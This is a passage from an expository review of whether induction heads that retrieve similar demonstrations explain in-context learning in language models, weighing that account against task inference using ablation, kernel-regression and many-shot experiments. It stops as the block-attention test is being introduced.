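# Can induction heads that retrieve similar examples explain in-context learning?

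## What are in-context learning, induction heads and task inference?

In-context learning (ICL) is when a language model gets better at a task because of material in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Usually, the prompt puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the new case, called the query. Researchers noticed the effect in OpenAI's GPT-2, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and do arithmetic with only a change of prompt. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that one simple kind of component, the induction head, might cause most ICL, though they described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

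*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", which should be continued with "Cairo". The two solved pairs are the demonstrations and Egypt is the query. Neither demonstration contains the answer, so it isn't obvious how the model uses them. The model may already link Egypt with Cairo from its training and need the demonstrations only to determine that a capital city should come next, since many other continuations would be reasonable after "Egypt" alone. Or it may find the earlier entries most like the new one and output the sort of thing that followed them. Both descriptions sound right when stated this vaguely, and one has to look at the model's internal mechanisms to see where they differ.

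### The induction circuit

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At each position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token there. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to these vectors. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information from one position to another.

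Each head computes three things from the vector at a position: an attention query, a key and a value. (The attention query is different from the query at the end of a prompt.) The head compares the attention query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the larger the share of attention its position gets, and the shares add up to 1. The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The values are therefore the information the head moves, and the match between queries and keys determines which positions it comes from. A head in a later layer works on vectors that earlier layers have altered, and the induction circuit depends on this.

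The circuit completes the pattern A B … A with B. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) give the example of a text that contains "vintage cars" once and later repeats "vintage", after which the circuit predicts "cars".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it. At "cars" it adds a record that the preceding token was "vintage". The vector at "cars" now holds both its own identity and that of its predecessor.
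2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "vintage" forms an attention query from the current token. The keys it compares with this query come from the records of preceding tokens. The key at "cars" matches, because its record reads "vintage", and most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The value at "cars" carries the identity of that token. The head's output raises the score for "cars" as the next token, and with it the probability.

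The head at the second "vintage" attends to "cars", not to the first "vintage". The circuit therefore needs a previous-token head, because nothing at "cars" would match without the record left in step 1. A single-layer model cannot build the circuit, because the induction head has to read what another head wrote in an earlier layer. The rule works for any A and B. As Olsson and colleagues stress, the head does not store a table of learned word pairs, so it can complete a pair that never appeared in training.

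Tracing these steps through the weights of a large model is hard, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. Olsson and colleagues require that the head attend to the token that would come next if the earlier pattern repeated (prefix matching), and that its output raise the score of that token (copying). They test for both on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In ordinary text, a head might attend to a word because it would fit well in the next position. Random tokens rule this out because only the repetition makes them predictable.

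The prefix-matching score puts a number on the first property. Take *s* random tokens and repeat them, leaving off the last one. Şahin and colleagues write the score of a head as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{j,k}$ is the share of attention that the head at position *j* gives to position *k*. Position *s* + *i*, in the second pass, holds the same token as position *i* in the first, so position *i* + 1 holds the token that followed it last time. With three random tokens, for instance, the fourth position repeats the first and should attend to the second, and the fifth should attend to the third. If the head gives those targets 0.9 and 0.7 of its attention, it scores 0.8. A perfect head scores 1.

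Papers differ in the details of this test. Crosbie and Shutova repeat 50 random tokens four times and average over five such sequences. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, average over 1,000 sequences and call the result the induction score. The appendix to Olsson and colleagues' paper describes the target as the tokens that "preceded" the earlier occurrence, but their account of the mechanism requires the tokens that followed it, which is how Crosbie and Shutova word the test.

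No score cleanly separates induction heads from other heads. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. Experiments therefore usually count the top few per cent of heads as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, take the top 2%. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that the score only identifies heads that behave like induction heads, and that confirming a true one would require analysing its mechanism. The score is also measured on repeated nonsense, and a head that scores highly there may well do other things on real text.

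### Retrieval and task inference

If the capitals prompt ends with a colon after "Egypt", the answer should come next. The literal circuit has no earlier "Egypt" to match, but it can match the earlier colons. The tokens after those colons are "Athens" and "Beijing", so an induction head at the final colon would raise the probability of these two capitals, neither of which is Egypt's.

Induction heads thus need a looser rule than exact matching to explain few-shot performance. Olsson and colleagues suggest a "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" version, in which the head matches tokens that are similar but not necessarily identical. Applied to demonstrations, this gives the retrieval explanation, which holds that gains arise because the model finds the demonstrations most similar to the query and copies their outputs. The gain is the rise in accuracy from adding demonstrations, compared with the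 same prompt with none or fewer. On this account, it depends on which demonstrations resemble the query and what labels they have, while demonstrations unlike the query contribute little.

Task inference is the rival explanation, in which the model forms a representation of the rule or task that the demonstrations share, such as "give the capital", and applies it to the query. The demonstrations serve as evidence about the rule, so once the rule is clear, it should matter little whether any of them resembles the query. The answer may be a word that appears nowhere in the prompt.

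The two accounts often predict the same output. Suppose a prompt asks for labels for film reviews. One demonstration calls a film boring and has the label "negative", and the query calls another film dull. A model would output "negative" whether it copied the label of the closest demonstration or inferred that the labels record sentiment, so a correct answer here is not evidence for one account over the other.

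Task inference itself covers two rather different abilities. Olsson and colleagues remark in a footnote that it is controversial whether a prompt teaches a model a new ability or only helps to locate one it has. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turn this into a distinction that experiments can use. Task recognition picks out a task already known from training. Task learning acquires an input-output mapping that the model did not already have. They define recognition by what it can do without. If only recognition is at work, then

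$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

On the left side of the equation, the model is given each input $x_i$ paired with its output $y_i$. On the right side, it is given the inputs and outputs without information about which belongs to which. The two sides are equal, so the pairing doesn't affect the probability of an answer $y$ for the query $x_{\text{test}}$. This is plausible for a task such as classifying film reviews, where a model that can already judge sentiment needs only the reviews and an unpaired set of "positive" and "negative" labels to identify the task.

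To separate the abilities, Pan and colleagues tested three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT) on 16 classification datasets, using three kinds of prompt. The first kind had the correct labels. The second drew each demonstration's label at random from the real label set, so the pairings of inputs and labels were uninformative and only recognition could help. The third replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt, and removed hints about the task from the wording, so the model had to use the pairings.

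With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of demonstrations increased, but even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points after 8 demonstrations. With meaningless labels, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models tested were as accurate as they were with the correct labels.

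Pan and colleagues concede that the climb might come from the model mapping the pattern back onto concepts from its training, in which case their "learning" would be an advanced form of recognition. A more important problem for the present question is that a model that only copied the label of the most similar demonstration would also pass the meaningless-label test. Good performance on that test shows that the model uses the pairings, but it doesn't show whether the model has formed a rule from them or copied from a similar example. The random-label result is harder to explain by retrieval, because copying random labels yields chance accuracy, so something other than copying must account for the 10 points.

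Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, report that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, a model's initial training on bulk text, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) tests for recognition more directly. It gives a model one demonstration, which pairs Germany with Berlin, then presents Japan and checks whether the label "Berlin" triggers the token "capital", in effect the name of the task. It found recognition on some datasets but not on others. The result for film reviews was unclear, as the word "sentiment" did not appear very prominently.

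### Extractive and abstractive tasks

Copying could solve a task only if the answer appears in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls such tasks extractive, and calls tasks abstractive if the model has to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. The capitals prompt is abstractive. Şahin and colleagues give an extractive example, "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the answer is "pen".

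A task can be extractive without being solvable by retrieval in the sense defined above. The answer, "pen", is in the query, but copying the demonstration's output would give "foil". The model still has to infer that the answer is the first word of the list.

The distinction is also less clear for tasks with few possible answers. Todd and colleagues count sentiment classification as abstractive, yet a prompt with several labelled reviews will almost certainly contain both "positive" and "negative". Likewise, when the task is to name a country's currency, a demonstration may already contain the correct answer, such as "euro". Şahin and colleagues point out that in such cases a model can score well by matching labels in the context. An abstractive task rules out this strategy only if the experimenter keeps the correct answer out of the demonstrations.

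### Two measures of in-context learning

Few-shot accuracy is the more familiar measure. The experimenter puts a few demonstrations before a query and counts how often the model answers correctly. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, use 10 demonstrations per prompt and 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. Demonstrations can improve accuracy greatly. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on six simple tasks, including naming a country's capital, and kept only the queries it answered correctly after 10 demonstrations. With no demonstrations, GPT-J answered 5.5% of these queries correctly.

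Token-loss difference needs no tasks or demonstrations. Loss is the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability: at position *t* it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came. Later tokens in a document tend to be easier to predict, because there is more context to go on. The measure compares two positions:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

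where each loss is an average over many documents. A larger value means more benefit from context. If the difference is 0.4 (the unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm), the model on average gives the correct token at position 500 about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct token at position 50. Olsson and colleagues say they chose the positions somewhat arbitrarily. The 500th token is near the end of their 512-token contexts, and by the 50th a reader would know the language and the kind of document.

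The sign of the "in-context learning score" is easy to misread. Olsson and colleagues define the score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative number means more in-context learning. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe the subtraction the other way round. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign. They also renamed the score "token-loss difference" because they thought the old name could be confused with few-shot accuracy.

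In-context learning can be measured by how well a model predicts late tokens or by its few-shot accuracy, and using one term for both invites confusion. Ordinary documents repeat names and phrases, so a model that is good at copying repeats will predict late tokens better even if it cannot follow demonstrations. Few-shot accuracy depends on which tasks the experimenter picks. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling the same heads could affect one measure far more than the other, so a claim about what "drives in-context learning" needs to specify the measure.

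### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model loses. The crudest way is to replace a head's output with zeros, as Olsson and colleagues do. In the version they mainly report, they also hold the attention patterns of all heads at their original values, so the missing output cannot change where later heads attend. Zeros may give later layers inputs unlike those they normally get, and the model may then fail for that reason alone. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, which removes whatever was specific to the current prompt and disrupts later layers less.

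Removing any few per cent of a model's heads may do some harm, so the effect of removing induction heads should be compared with that of removing an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Crosbie and Shutova draw these from the same layers as the induction heads. They also use a more precise method, attention knockout, which leaves a head running but blocks it from attending to tokens that followed similar tokens earlier. If knockout hurts performance about as much as removing the whole head, the induction pattern was probably what mattered. Ablation alone shows only that the model needed the head, because it also removes anything else the head does.

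Activation patching instead adds something to a run that lacks it, by copying in an internal activation from another run of the model. Todd and colleagues run the model on many good prompts for a task and record each head's average output at the last token. They then run it on prompts with shuffled labels, so that the demonstrations no longer show a consistent relation. During each of these runs, they replace one head's output with its recorded average and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. If the probability of "Cairo" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, that head's effect is 0.2. Averaging over many prompts removes most of the details of individual countries, so such a rise must come largely from something the prompts have in common, such as the task or the sort of word it calls for.

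## Why might retrieving similar examples explain the gains?

The retrieval explanation grew out of a broader hypothesis about prediction. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, together with similar circuits that accept approximate matches, carry out most of the in-context learning in large models. Most of their evidence concerns token-loss difference rather than few-shot accuracy, and later work suggests that this measure mostly reflects copying. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for example, disabling induction heads reduced token-loss difference more than disabling heads that carry information about the task did, but it reduced few-shot accuracy less.

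### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and gave six arguments. Two of the arguments use experiments that changed a model and measured the effect, so they provide evidence about cause.

The first causal argument comes from ablation. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference. Disabling most other heads increased it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because damaging a model's ordinary prediction leaves more for context to contribute. They call the ablation evidence only suggestive for small models that also have MLP layers, which process each position separately, because heads and MLPs can interact in ways that ablating a head doesn't reveal. They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models.

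The other causal argument comes from altering the architecture. To make an induction circuit possible even in a one-layer model, Olsson and colleagues let each head blend the key at position *j* with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. The blend performs the previous-token step, so the model doesn't need an earlier layer for it. One-layer models with this change developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. An induction mechanism is therefore enough to produce the improvement, though larger models may also use other mechanisms.

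Two more arguments are correlational or rest on analogy. During training, token-loss difference rises abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads appear in the same window. The predictions that change are those induction heads should affect. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursley" on its later appearances. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" each time before. But Olsson and colleagues note that the rise and the induction heads could share a cause. Models may at this point learn to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads may be only one result. They add that they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model.

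They also argue that because small and large models go through the same change, with similar measurements before and after, the simplest assumption is that the same mechanism is responsible in both. However, this similarity makes few-shot performance harder to explain. Token-loss difference ends up at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, but Pan and colleagues found that larger models make much better use of demonstrations with meaningless labels. Token-loss difference therefore doesn't seem to measure whatever improves with size in their experiment.

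The fifth argument is mechanistic. Olsson and colleagues could read the induction algorithm from the weights of a small model. An induction head must help with later tokens, because longer text gives it more matches to use. This shows that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but not how much. The last argument rests on examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads that pass the random-token test also match in more abstract ways. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational, and call the overall case circumstantial.

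Even in tiny models, exact matching doesn't account for everything an induction head does. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in a comment published with the paper. In two-layer attention-only models, he replaced the induction head's attention with a rule that attended to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference that ablating the head produced. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. The remaining quarter must come from something else in the head's attention, possibly looser matching.

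### From exact matches to a weighted vote

One head in the 13-billion-parameter model did something close to few-shot classification. Olsson and colleagues gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1", "July bird: 0", "purple frog: 2" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions in earlier lines of the same category, compared with the 25% or so expected from indiscriminate attention across four equally common categories. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with the query.

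The head could do this even if the rule is never stated. It needs earlier layers to represent January as similar to April and a bird as similar to a fish. It can then match on those representations to find a line with the right label.

Attention already has the right form for this. Suppose a prompt has several demonstrations, and let $s_i$ be the similarity between the query and the input of demonstration *i*. The share of attention that demonstration *i* receives is

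$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

and the score for a label *y* is the sum of the shares of the demonstrations that carry it:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{i:\,y_i = y} w_i$$

This is a weighted vote. Each demonstration votes for its own label, and the exponential gives similar demonstrations far larger votes than dissimilar ones.

The induction circuit needs only a modest change to carry out such a vote. In the "vintage cars" example, the key at "cars" encoded the preceding token. In a prompt of film reviews, the key at each label has to summarize the whole review before it, so some earlier head must move that summary to the label. The attention query at the end of the prompt describes the new review, and the value at each label carries "positive" or "negative".

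Take the query "Never dull for a moment" and the demonstrations below. The similarities are invented for illustration.

| Demonstration | Label | Similarity | Weight among the first four | Weight among all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dull for two whole hours" | negative | 3 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| "A moment of real joy" | positive | 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| "Lovely songs" | positive | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "Superb acting" | positive | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
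| "Never boring for a second" | positive | 5 | – | 0.86 |

With the first four demonstrations, the vote is 0.81 to 0.19 for "negative", which is wrong. The fifth demonstration is so close to the query that it gets 0.86 of the weight, which changes the answer to "positive" without the model learning anything about sentiment. A longer prompt is more likely to include a demonstration close to the query, so accuracy can rise with the number of demonstrations even if the model never infers a rule. The same might be true of prompts with hundreds of demonstrations.

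The outcome also depends on how sharply the scores differ. If we multiply every similarity by a number β, then at β = 0 the first four demonstrations have equal votes and "positive" wins three to one. At β = 1, the closest demonstration's label wins. As β grows further, that demonstration's share of the vote approaches 1, and the vote becomes a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the best match.

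A model needs sharper scores for long prompts than for short ones. At β = 1, a demonstration with similarity 3 has about 20 times the vote of one with similarity 0, so 21 unrelated demonstrations with the opposite label would outvote it. To retrieve from hundreds of demonstrations, the model must favor near matches even more strongly.

### Soft matching in induction circuits

The weighted vote would be of little interest if induction circuits could only count exact matches. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that a two-layer circuit can also give weight to partial ones. They consider sequences in which the next token depends on the previous *k* tokens. In their construction, *k* heads in the first layer each copy one of the preceding *k* tokens into every position. A single head in the second layer then compares the latest *k* tokens with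 the *k* tokens before each earlier position. In the simplest case, the probability of a next token *m* is

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} \exp(\beta c_s)}{\sum_s \exp(\beta c_s)}$$

where $x_s$ is the token at position *s* and $c_s$ counts how many of the *k* tokens before it match the current ones. This is the weighted vote again, with similarity equal to β times the number of matching tokens.

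For instance, let *k* = 2 and β = 2, and suppose the text ends with "the old". An earlier "the old man" matches both tokens and gives "man" a weight of $e^4$, about 55. "An old dog" matches one token and gives "dog" a weight of $e^2$, about 7. A passage with no match has a weight of 1. If the text contains one of each, "man" gets 87% of the total weight and "dog" 12%. Without the exact match, "dog" would get 88%. The circuit therefore relies on the closest partial match when there is no exact one, without needing a separate rule. When β is very large, only exact matches count if there are any, which is the case earlier analyses of induction heads studied.

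D'Angelo and colleagues then trained small transformers on sequences with a vocabulary of five tokens and *k* = 2 to see whether they would learn this circuit. In one experiment, contexts that shared their most recent token tended to have similar continuations, so partial matches helped predict the next token. The models, including ordinary two-layer transformers with MLPs, learned first-layer heads that copied the preceding one or two tokens and a second-layer head that attended to both full and partial matches. In the models whose weights could be read directly, a match on the most recent token counted more than a match on the older one, which suits these sequences.

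When partial matches were uninformative and the sequence began with a special start token, the trained models gave weight to exact matches and to the start token instead. So whether an induction circuit learns to use partial matches depends on whether they are useful in training. The circuit compares tokens one position at a time and counts identical ones, so it treats "dull" and "boring" as no more alike than "dull" and "Tuesday". It would need richer representations from earlier layers to match by meaning, as in the film-review example.

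Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found similar behaviour in a full-sized open model, Mistral-7B. He measured the attention of all 1,024 heads on passages from four novels. For each earlier token, he counted how many of the tokens just before it matched the tokens ending at the current position, and compared the attention it received with the head's average at that distance. Tokens received 1.7 times the average after a one-token match, 3.8 times after a two-token match, and 4.6 times after a match of three or more.

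Some heads did more than count shared tokens. Oskin selected 16 heads that help predict the next word by reading from an earlier occurrence of the current word, and compared them with a simple rule that picks the occurrence preceded by the longest matching run of words. The heads and the rule picked the same occurrence about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, only the heads' pick gave the right continuation, and in roughly four-fifths of those, it had no matching token directly before it. In one passage, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach", from an earlier "to tell the coach" in the same scene.

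If this carries over to few-shot prompts, it is close to what the retrieval explanation requires. A head at the final colon matches every earlier colon exactly, so it must select among the demonstrations by content. But Oskin tested prose and didn't disable any heads, so his evidence shows where attention goes, not how removing it would affect the model. He also notes that cases where the heads and the rule disagree necessarily have little overlap. The classic induction pattern made up only 1.7% of attention after he excluded positions that absorb unused attention. A small share of attention can still matter a great deal for prediction, but most of the heads' remaining attention followed other patterns.

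Distance may be a more serious problem. When a question named a planted item by its exact word, Mistral-7B could find it 32,000 tokens back about nine times in ten. When the question described the item without sharing any content words with it, the model succeeded at least nine times in ten from about a thousand tokens away and almost never at 32,000. Oskin found the same failure in a model with 70 billion parameters at 128,000 tokens. These were questions about facts in a document, so they don't directly test the use of demonstrations. Still, if demonstrations resemble the query in meaning but not in wording, retrieval may work much better in short prompts than in very long ones.

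### In-context learning as kernel regression

Statisticians have used the weighted vote since the 1960s and call it kernel regression, or the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. It predicts the value at a new point by averaging the known values at other points, giving nearby points more weight. The kernel is the function that turns closeness into weight. According to *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), ordinary attention is exactly this estimator with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, kernel when the keys and attention queries all have length 1. A larger β corresponds to a narrower bell, which gives distant points less weight.

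*Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) proves that a transformer can compute the estimator exactly, and its plots show attention scores closely following a Gaussian kernel for prompts of 8, 16 and 32 examples. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) gives a related account that treats attention as a step of gradient descent, in which the model adjusts its prediction to fit the demonstrations and similarity determines how strongly each one affects the query. These results show what attention can compute, but they don't establish that language models compute it when they read a few-shot prompt, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that nothing in the models' design enforces it.

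Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tried to answer that question with a theorem and a test. The theorem assumes that training text comes from a mixture of many tasks, each of which produces text by moving between hidden states. It compares two predictors. One is the ideal Bayesian predictor, which weighs every possible task by how well it fits the prompt. The other is the kernel vote

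$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i e(y_i)\,K(x, x_i)}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

where $e(y_i)$ stands for the label of demonstration *i* and $K(x, x_i)$ for its similarity to the query. As the number of demonstrations grows, the two predictions converge, up to an error that depends on how far the task's text differs from the training text as a whole.

Han and colleagues argue that a real model is more likely to use the vote than the direct Bayesian calculation. The direct calculation needs more consecutive steps as the prompt gets longer, but a model has a fixed number of layers. The vote needs one attention layer after earlier layers have summarised each input.

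The theorem doesn't show that models retrieve similar examples rather than infer the task, though. The ideal Bayesian predictor itself infers the task. The proof shows that, with enough demonstrations, this predictor becomes nearly certain which task produced them, and that the vote approximates the right answers for that task. So if the assumptions hold, a model that infers the task and a model that retrieves similar examples will give nearly the same answers to a long enough prompt. The case for retrieval therefore has to rest on evidence from inside the model.

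Han and colleagues tested GPT-J, which has 448 attention heads, on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews. For each head, they used the highest attention it gave to any token in a demonstration as a vote for that demonstration's label, then checked whether the winning label matched the model's answer. The best head reproduced 89.2% of the model's answers. On five other datasets, the best head for each reproduced between 63% and 84%.

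These numbers are encouraging but weaker evidence than they seem, because Han and colleagues chose the best of 448 heads after seeing the results, and on tasks with two labels, a head with no connection to the answer would agree with it about half the time. Their figure for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, is also hard to believe. They report that a vote using one head's weights was 97.4% accurate, compared with 38.3% for GPT-J itself.

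The larger problem is that the model's classification may cause the heads' votes, rather than the other way around. The successful heads were mostly in layers 16 to 21 of 28, by which point the model may already have classified the query review. If it has classified it as positive, a head might attend to the "positive" labels because they match that classification. Han and colleagues didn't disable or alter these heads, so they can't rule this out.

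Han and colleagues also name two facts that their account can't explain. The result of a vote doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations, but that order affects how well language models perform. Models can also still perform fairly well when the labels are random. Han and colleagues suggest that models combine the vote with other abilities that don't depend on the demonstrations' labels. Part of the gain would then come from something like task recognition.

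This explanation also depends on what "similar" means. Han and colleagues found that the successful heads tended to attend to demonstrations that resembled the query in the next words the model would predict after each text alone, though the correlation was modest. *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* describes a hand-built system that works on the same principle. It searches the context for exact matches and fuzzy ones, and scores the fuzzy ones with a neural network trained to treat texts as similar if they lead to similar continuations. The system improved next-token prediction by up to 25 percentage points over other interpretable models, so retrieval from context can improve prediction considerably, but the network does part of the prediction when it scores similarity.

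Whether two demonstrations count as similar also depends on the task. Two reviews of horror films, one admiring and one scathing, are similar if the labels record genre and dissimilar if they record sentiment. A model with one fixed measure of similarity would do badly on one of these tasks. If the measure adapts to the labels in the prompt, the model has inferred something about the task before it retrieves anything. The retrieval explanation is most distinctive and makes its clearest predictions when similarity is fixed in advance.

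### What the explanation predicts

If the retrieval explanation is right, four things should follow.

1. Gains should grow with the closeness of the best match. If an experimenter removes the most similar demonstrations and replaces them with others from the same task, accuracy should fall sharply. Task inference predicts little change if the rule stays clear. Han and colleagues cite earlier findings that demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the query improve accuracy. This is what retrieval predicts, but similar demonstrations could also make the relevant rule easier to infer.

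2. Gains should depend on correct labels, above all on the labels of the closest demonstrations. In the four-review example, changing the label with a weight of 0.81 would reverse the answer, while changing one with a weight of 0.04 would hardly matter. If the model uses the labels as evidence about a general rule, a wrong label should do similar damage wherever it appears. With random labels, accuracy should fall to chance, which is not what Pan and colleagues found.

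3. Gains should vanish when the induction heads are disabled, and should survive when the same number of other heads are disabled. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this result for synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and disabling randomly chosen heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Few-shot tasks are a harder test, because the sequences in this experiment had no meaning that a model could recognise from training.

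4. Gains should not extend to answers that are absent from the prompt. In the capitals example, the vote leaves nothing for "Cairo". The start token in D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit doesn't help, since it adds the same small probability to every word in the vocabulary. Olsson and colleagues allow for a looser kind of copying, in which the output only resembles the token that the head attends to. One of their induction heads attends to the matching word in another language while the model translates. But it scored only 0.20 on their test of copying, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally, and they suspect that later layers have to process its output further. To get from "Athens" to "Cairo", a model would likewise need a step that combines Egypt with the relation between Greece and Athens, and a vote over the labels in the prompt has no such step.

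## Do gains from hundreds of examples come from finding similar ones?

Researchers can use long prompts to test whether gains grow with the closeness of the best match, because a larger random set of demonstrations usually contains a closer match. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) studied many-shot prompts, which contain hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and concluded that models benefit from them mainly by retrieving relevant examples. Their study provides the best behavioural evidence for the retrieval explanation.

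### Longer prompts and closer matches

Bertsch and colleagues used five datasets in which a model assigns a label to a short text. TREC sorts questions into 6 types, and TREC-fine sorts the same questions into 50. NLU and Clinic-150 contain requests to a digital assistant, with 68 and 151 labels. Banking-77 contains messages from bank customers, with 77 labels. For example, "My physical card is not working" gets the label "card not working". Most of the models were versions of Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, including two that other developers had adapted to read 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues drew the demonstrations at random, averaged the results over ten draws, and allowed the models to output only valid labels.

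Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised the 80,000-token model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across the five datasets. Accuracy took more demonstrations to level off on datasets with more labels. The model reached 95% of its best accuracy after 75 demonstrations on TREC, but needed 750 on Banking-77 and 1,000 on Clinic-150.

Copying would produce this pattern. If 77 labels are equally common, ten random demonstrations include the right one about 12% of the time, a hundred include it about 73% of the time, and a thousand almost always do. A model that can only copy labels can't be more accurate than that. But a model that works out what each label means also needs examples of each one, so it too would improve more slowly when there are many labels.

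Choosing similar demonstrations is a more direct test. For each query, Bertsch and colleagues searched the training set with BM25, a search formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives more weight to rare words. On Banking-77, one demonstration chosen this way gave an accuracy 51.5 points higher than one chosen at random. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage fell to 4.9 points. In the longest prompts, random selection lowered accuracy by no more than 5 points on any dataset.

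If the model works by retrieving similar examples, long prompts help because 1,500 random examples will include some that are similar to the test input, and the model can find them itself. A random handful won't include any, so in a short prompt the experimenter has to select them. The accuracies fit this explanation well. On Banking-77, the original Llama-2 has room for only about 100 examples, but it reached 93.2% when BM25 chose them. The 80,000-token version has room for 1,750, but it never exceeded 88.1% with random ones. The short prompt of similar examples beat the long random one on four of the five datasets.

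But in the short prompts, BM25, rather than the model, found the similar examples. The 51.5-point advantage shows that a similar demonstration is very useful when it is the only one in the prompt, and a model could benefit from it by repeating the only label it has been given. The advantage doesn't show that a model given 1,500 demonstrations picks out the similar ones. The fact that it shrinks doesn't show this either, because a model that infers rules would also depend less on the choice of examples once it had plenty of them.

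Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, found a similar pattern in two of Google's Gemini models, with up to 200 demonstrations. On TREC with 50 labels, accuracy with similar demonstrations barely changed after the first 50, while accuracy with random ones kept rising. They also tried prompts with the 20 most similar demonstrations and up to 180 random ones. These matched or beat the best of the other selection methods, which included using only similar demonstrations. So most of the benefit of similarity seems to come from the first few close matches, as the weighted vote implies.

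When Bertsch and colleagues included the query itself among 250 demonstrations, the two long-context versions of Llama-2 gave its label about 98% of the time. The models can therefore find an exact repeat among hundreds of examples, although most queries have only approximate matches. Bertsch and colleagues also found that shuffling the demonstrations changed less than half as many answers at 1,000 demonstrations as at 10. A weighted vote ignores order, so the models behave more like one with long prompts than with short ones.

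Some of the gain comes from learning which labels are permitted, which requires neither a similar example nor a rule that connects inputs with labels. Bertsch and colleagues also tested two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on Clinic-150 with between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations, this time without restricting the output to valid labels. Accuracy levelled off early, and part of the improvement came from the models inventing fewer labels.

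### The block-attention test

Bertsch and colleagues tested how models use long prompts by restricting attention between demonstrations. Normally each demonstration can attend to every earlier one, so a model could gradually build up a rule as it processes the prompt. The researchers divided the demonstrations into blocks and let each demonstration attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block of the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. This restriction should hurt performance a lot if models gain by relating distant demonstrations to one another, but only a little if they gain by selecting examples once they reach the query.

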